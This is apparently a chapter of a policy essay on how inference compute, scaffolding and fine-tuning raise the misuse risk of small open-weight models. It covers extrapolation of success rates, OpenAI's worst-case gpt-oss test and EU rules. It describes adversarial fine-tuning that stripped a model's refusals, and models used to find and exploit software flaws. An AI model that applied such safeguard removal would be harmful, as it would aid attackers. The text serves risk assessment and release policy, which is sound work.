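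Even for people limited to a home graphics card, the comparison should include older small models, which nobody can withdraw now that they have been released. In Sun and colleagues' study of phone apps, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters completed 39 of 50 misuse tasks. If a new model completed 45, its absolute risk would be high, but it would complete only six more tasks than the older one. A new small model adds the most risk when it can do something harmful on home hardware that no earlier small model could do with the same equipment.

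Each new generation of small models brings to home computers some of what the best closed models could do about a year earlier. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders, and on these figures, defenders have longer to prepare for small models than for large open ones. Falling prices shorten that time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that fall comes from better models, which don't make weights already released cheaper to run, but cheaper hardware does.

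### Ord on compute spent at use and compute spent in training

The four premises assume that users supply much of the compute that determines performance. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord asks what would change if inference became the main way to improve AI. The answer depends on whether developers mostly use the extra compute to serve users or to train new models.

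When a model needs more inference compute to perform well, anyone who downloads or steals its weights still has to pay for that compute. If it needs 100 times more compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord therefore argued that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous.

This is compatible with the claim that added compute makes small models riskier, because the total cost depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a task normally costs one cent, and a user spends 1,000 times as much on it. One task then costs $10, which almost anyone can afford, but a million tasks cost $10 million. In the October 2025 version of the essay, Ord wrote only that open weights would matter "somewhat" less, and added that some misuse could increase. Someone who needs high performance on just a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon,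 would have more models to choose from. How many more depends on how well those models can perform with added compute.

Ord also explains why this weakens rules based on training compute. His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about 5.5 × 10^23 operations in training, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. By Ord's rule, about 63 times the usual inference compute would make gpt-oss-20b perform like a model trained at that threshold. Ord warns that many methods reach a plateau, so the calculation is better read as a reason to distrust the threshold for small models than as a prediction of what gpt-oss-20b can do.

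In the second case, the developer gives a model a lot of inference compute, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without it, and repeats the process. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The final network reached professional strength even without searching ahead, although search still made it far stronger. Ord thinks the same process could speed up progress in language models, but does not think it is certain to work. It would also make progress harder to follow, because a company could use much stronger models internally than it sells.

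For small open models, the second case has the opposite effect from the first. The developer pays for the compute once, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the improvement. A test of the weights therefore captures more of the risk, provided it lets the model reason at full length. VibeThinker-3B and the other small models trained on stronger models' reasoning are partial examples. Both trends are under way, so neither case fully describes small models.

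### Whether the argument proves too much

Any tool is more dangerous when its user has money, skill and other tools, but nobody expects the makers of laptops or programming languages to assess everything a criminal could add to them. Taken to the extreme, the argument would imply that even a program that writes random text is dangerous, since with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker it could solve any problem with a checkable answer.

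The objection is right about any version of the argument that doesn't specify the equipment. Effective risk is meaningful only for a stated budget, set of tools and kind of user. It should also count only what those users couldn't already do with the same equipment and an older model. By this test, an ordinary laptop adds almost no risk, because would-be attackers already have one. The random program also adds almost none, because no realistic budget would make it useful.

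Wei and colleagues draw a similar boundary by excluding help from outside sources, because such help makes it unclear how much of the risk comes from the model. They also point out that liability law in the United States may require a developer to consider foreseeable modifications. A manufacturer need not anticipate every misuse of its product, but it can't ignore an easy change that it knows many buyers will make. Adding a public scaffold to a model and leaving a computer running overnight is a change of this kind.

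Ord identifies a harder problem for regulators. Thresholds based on training compute aim to pick out dangerous models, but a threshold that counts inference would depend on how each person uses a model, which the developer can't know when it publishes the weights. The four-premise argument therefore justifies testing a model with the scaffolding and inference compute that users could plausibly give it, but doesn't by itself justify banning small models or treating them all as dangerous.

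### What defenders gain

Defenders can add the same compute and tools, so a release that makes attacks easier may also prevent some. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Zhang adds that attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders have to cover them all, and cites an early expert poll suggesting that attackers may have a short-term advantage.

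Who benefits depends largely on who acts first. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an equipped small model has a 50% chance of finding each. If the company never scans the program, an attacker using the model finds ten flaws on average. If the company scans first with the same model and fixes what it finds, ten flaws remain on average, and the attacker finds five of them if each search is independent. If the model tends to find the same flaws every time, the attacker finds almost none, because the company has already fixed them. In this example, the release helps only a company that scans and repairs its software, and many organizations do neither.

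Fixes can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as find flaws.

In the autumn of 2026, more than a month after the weights of the large open model GLM-5.3 were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed, and that even an open release of Claude Mythos Preview would have been more or less fine. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was less comfortable with the word "fine". Lambert also stressed that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step in a real attack, and that open models have helped to balance attack and defense.

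A month without a disaster is weak evidence, and nobody has shown how much of October's activity came from open-weight models. If the effects of GLM-5.3 turn out to be manageable, a much weaker small model should add less to cyberattacks on well-defended companies. This reasoning doesn't apply to fraud against individuals, who can't find and patch their own weaknesses the way companies can with software.

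## Allowing for later enhancement when deciding on release

A developer has to allow for later improvements before it publishes a model's weights, because it can do very little about those improvements afterwards. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, restrict risky features, and withdraw it if a new scaffold makes it dangerous. Davidson and colleagues argue that a company that monitors its model like this needs a smaller safety margin. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once the weights are public, though it can keep them private at first and release them later.

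A published model can become more capable without further effort from its developer. Hardware gets cheaper, new software runs the same weights faster, and people publish better scaffolds and training data. In 2026, Raoof and colleagues nearly doubled the average score of Qwen3-32B on agent benchmarks, using weights Alibaba had released the year before.

Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound. They suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures taking effect at a level of ability below the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

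### A worked allowance

A developer can estimate the allowance in five steps:

1. Measure how success rises with the token budget.
2. Choose the budget of the people it is worried about.
3. Extend the curve to that budget if testing there is impractical.
4. Add a margin for better scaffolds.
5. Compare the result with the danger threshold.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, or about 1.4 tenfold increases. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, as it roughly did in AISI's tests, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 percentage points.

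Suppose the developer is worried about someone with one home graphics card and a free weekend. On the earlier estimate, an agent run of 100 million tokens, most of them reused text, takes about six hours on such a card. A run of 500 million tokens would take about 30 hours and cost less than $6. Since 500 million tokens is ten times AISI's larger budget, the trend gives a success rate of about 48%.

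Suppose the developer expects someone to publish a scaffold soon that does the same work with a third of the tokens. That has the same effect as tripling the budget, which adds about 8.5 points and brings the estimate to 56%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model is over it, although it scored only 5% in the short test.

With the same allowance, any model that scores about 24% or more at 50 million tokens would reach the threshold. At 2 million tokens, even a model that solved nothing could reach 51% if its success then rose at the same rate, so no score at that budget is low enough to rule out reaching the threshold.

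AISI suggests extrapolating from shorter runs because long tests of frontier models are expensive. But small models are cheap to run, so their developers can often test at the larger budget directly. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 500 million tokens per attempt, would take about 10,500 card-hours. A hundred home cards could finish in four and a half days, for about $2,000 at the earlier hourly cost. The developer would then need to extrapolate only to larger budgets.

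### Why the extrapolation may fail

A straight line through two points can hold only over a limited range. In AISI's example, the line reaches 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion. Further measurements between 2 million and 50 million tokens would show whether the curve already bends in that range.

The estimate will be too high if the model stops improving. It may lack a skill that the remaining tasks require, or spend the extra tokens repeating a failed action, as very small models often do. AISI's evidence comes from frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and the older models it tested gained less from large budgets. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

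A capability estimate will be too low if the test limited what the model could do. A scaffold may remove an obstacle that stopped the model at every token budget, and further training can raise its success rate at every budget. Users can also divide their tokens differently, for example into ten separate attempts of 50 million tokens instead of one of 500 million. If each attempt has a 30% chance of solving any given task, ten independent attempts will solve about 97% of the tasks. If the model always solves the same 30% of tasks, the extra attempts add nothing. A developer needs results for each task to tell which case applies.

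Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the scores of 5% and 30% each came from 100 independent attempts, the 95% range for the estimate at 500 million tokens would run from about 32% to 64%, which is too wide to show whether the model is above or below a 50% threshold.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a published one much further.

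The team worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version on biology, using a web browser, and another on 264 security exercises, using a browser and a command line. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three large open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

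In biology, the training raised scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, though it did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model scored about as well without the extra training. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, despite the small biological risk this might add.

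In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wei and colleagues achieved a much larger relative gain with a tiny budget, but they used easier exercises and an older model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which probably left less to gain.

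The study also tried some uses of extra inference compute. Voting did not help on the one biology test where the team tried it. In cybersecurity, having the model choose among several possible next actions helped only slightly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once. They think well-funded attackers could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

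Wallace and colleagues note that their scaffolds were simple, so a better one might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the study found. They also note that they did not give the other open-weight models the same training and tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead. The study therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available more strongly than the claim that it could do little harm.

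The study by Wallace and colleagues provides less evidence about small models because they did not test gpt-oss-20b. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

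The study has since influenced guidance for other developers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, cites it and calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It distinguishes four kinds of user:

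- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published tools and ways around safeguards.
- **Skilled developers** have a single machine with AI chips and use public software to fine-tune or edit the model.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

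An open release reaches all four groups at once, and they can help each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. Testing only what an ordinary user could do alone would therefore underestimate the risk.

The framework recommends treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed models, because more people can modify them and nobody supervises their use. It gives no figure for the difference. It recommends an overall judgment that also considers how well society can withstand the harm.

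A release then falls into one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. If the risk is intermediate, they should restrict access or widen it in stages, and if it is unacceptable, they should suspend the release. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners for testing, then offered wider access through its online service, and published the weights last. The partners could therefore look for problems while Z.ai could still withhold the weights.

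Under the framework, developers should also repeat the affected tests after any material change in training, tool use, agent abilities or release method. A better scaffold found before release can therefore change the decision. After release, developers can still use new test results to warn defenders and help set the margin for the next model.

The framework covers only models near the frontier in some area of risk, and recommends simpler tests and self-governance for those well below it. Its argument that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because those models are hard to run, does not apply to a model that runs on a home computer. The framework is also much more specific about fine-tuning and other changes to the weights than about inference compute, and it sets no token budget for any of the four kinds of user. A developer could assign each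 kind a budget and repeat the calculation above.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with inference compute more directly. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

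Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities during testing. The Code's examples include fine-tuning and adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and tools. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could. They must also test the model the way people are likely to use it. This includes testing it with any software they know people already use with similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model. For a small open-weight model, such software could include a published scaffold such as AISLE's scanner.

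The Code also requires a safety margin to account for later improvements in capability and for abilities the tests failed to bring out, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. One listed reason to update the assessment is an increase in inference compute that materially changes the model's abilities.

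Some of the Code's remedies don't work for open weights. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model if the risk becomes unacceptable, but withdrawing an open model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Code does list initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure.

The Code also exempts developers from using outside testers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. This could be a problem for small models because two models with equal scores at a small token budget can differ widely at a larger one. A careful developer would compare them at several budgets.

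### Legal thresholds based on training compute

These requirements apply only to models with "systemic risk", which probably excludes most small models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, about 18 times what gpt-oss-20b used. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They worry that the threshold will soon cover too many models, and suggest considering capability as well as compute.

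The European Commission can individually designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some less advanced models may pose such risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding.

The EU threshold counts computation that improves a model before release, including inference used to generate synthetic training data, but not the inference that users run afterwards. US state laws take a similar approach. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same figure for training.

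Adding users' inference to these totals would hardly change them. gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, so a run of 500 million tokens takes at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations. That is roughly 1/150,000 of the compute used to train the model, yet such a run could greatly raise its chance of completing a task. A law meant to account for inference compute would therefore need to rely on tests of what models can do with that compute.

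### What developers promise

Most developers' safety policies say little about later enhancement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies in December 2025. One of its 65 criteria was whether a policy explains how scaffolding, fine-tuning and similar improvements affect the assessment of a model. Seven companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Anthropic's policy takes widely available enhancements into account, and Microsoft's commits the company to retesting models at least every six months to check for progress in such methods.

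The companies differed even more on whether their policies justify the methods they use to bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI scored 90%, while five companies scored zero. The scores measure what the companies commit to in their policies, and their practice may be better or worse. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists reports of flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and of results from five attempts in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

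Stelling and colleagues' sample included Meta, Nvidia and other companies that release open weights, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, which develop many of the leading open-weight models. Microsoft's six-monthly tests would help less with an open-weight model, because its developer could not withdraw it after a worrying result.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous, which reduces the margin it needs. One way is to remove dangerous material, such as information useful for cyberattacks, from the training data.

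Extra attempts might undo part of the removal's benefit. Suppose the removal lowers a model's success rate on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the model then had an 80% chance on every task, two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time. The gain from a second attempt would be smaller if the model tended to fail the same tasks each time. Testing the model with several attempts and a good scaffold would show how much protection the removal provides.

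The evidence on removing dangerous material from training data is mixed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it one of the most durable protections available, citing studies in which models that had never seen such material resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards. However, a scaffold can supply the missing information while the model is running. When OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological abilities. Removing only part of the material may not be enough, and cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

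### Margins that are too wide or too narrow

If the margin is wide enough, no model can pass. The table uses the same trend of 18 points per tenfold increase and the same 50% threshold. For each budget a developer might worry about, it shows roughly the highest score a model could get at 50 million tokens and still stay below the threshold at that budget.

| Budget | Time on one home card | Highest acceptable score | With a scaffold that needs a third of the tokens |
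|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 3 hours | 50% | 41% |
| 500 million | 30 hours | 32% | 24% |
| 5 billion | 12.5 days | 14% | 6% |
| 50 billion | 4 months | None | None |

In the last row, even a model that solved nothing at 50 million tokens would fail. That result depends on extending the trend a thousandfold, and there is little support for doing so. It also assumes that a single run continues for four months, since extra cards can't speed up a chain of dependent steps. A developer should therefore be able to say who would use the assumed budget and why it would help them.

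Blocking a small model deprives people of its benefits. Clinics can use such models without sending patient records to another company, and people can run them without a reliable internet connection or adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Withholding a new model also prevents little harm if an older small model would do nearly as well with the same enhancements. But Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over several releases, so developers also need to consider absolute risk.

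Setting too narrow a margin is a different kind of mistake, because the developer can't correct it. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 units but has an 8% chance of causing harm worth 100. Releasing immediately is worth 2 units on average. If the developer waits three months, it loses a tenth of the benefits but learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and can release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth about 8.3 units on average, so it is the better choice even though immediate release also has a positive expected value.

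Releasing immediately becomes the better choice if similar models are already available and the release would add at most 5 units of harm. It is then worth 9.6 units, compared with at most 8.6 for waiting. A delay is therefore easiest to justify when no earlier small model could do the same harm. Even then, a delay is worthwhile only if the developer uses the time to learn something, for example by running long tests or giving outside experts early access.
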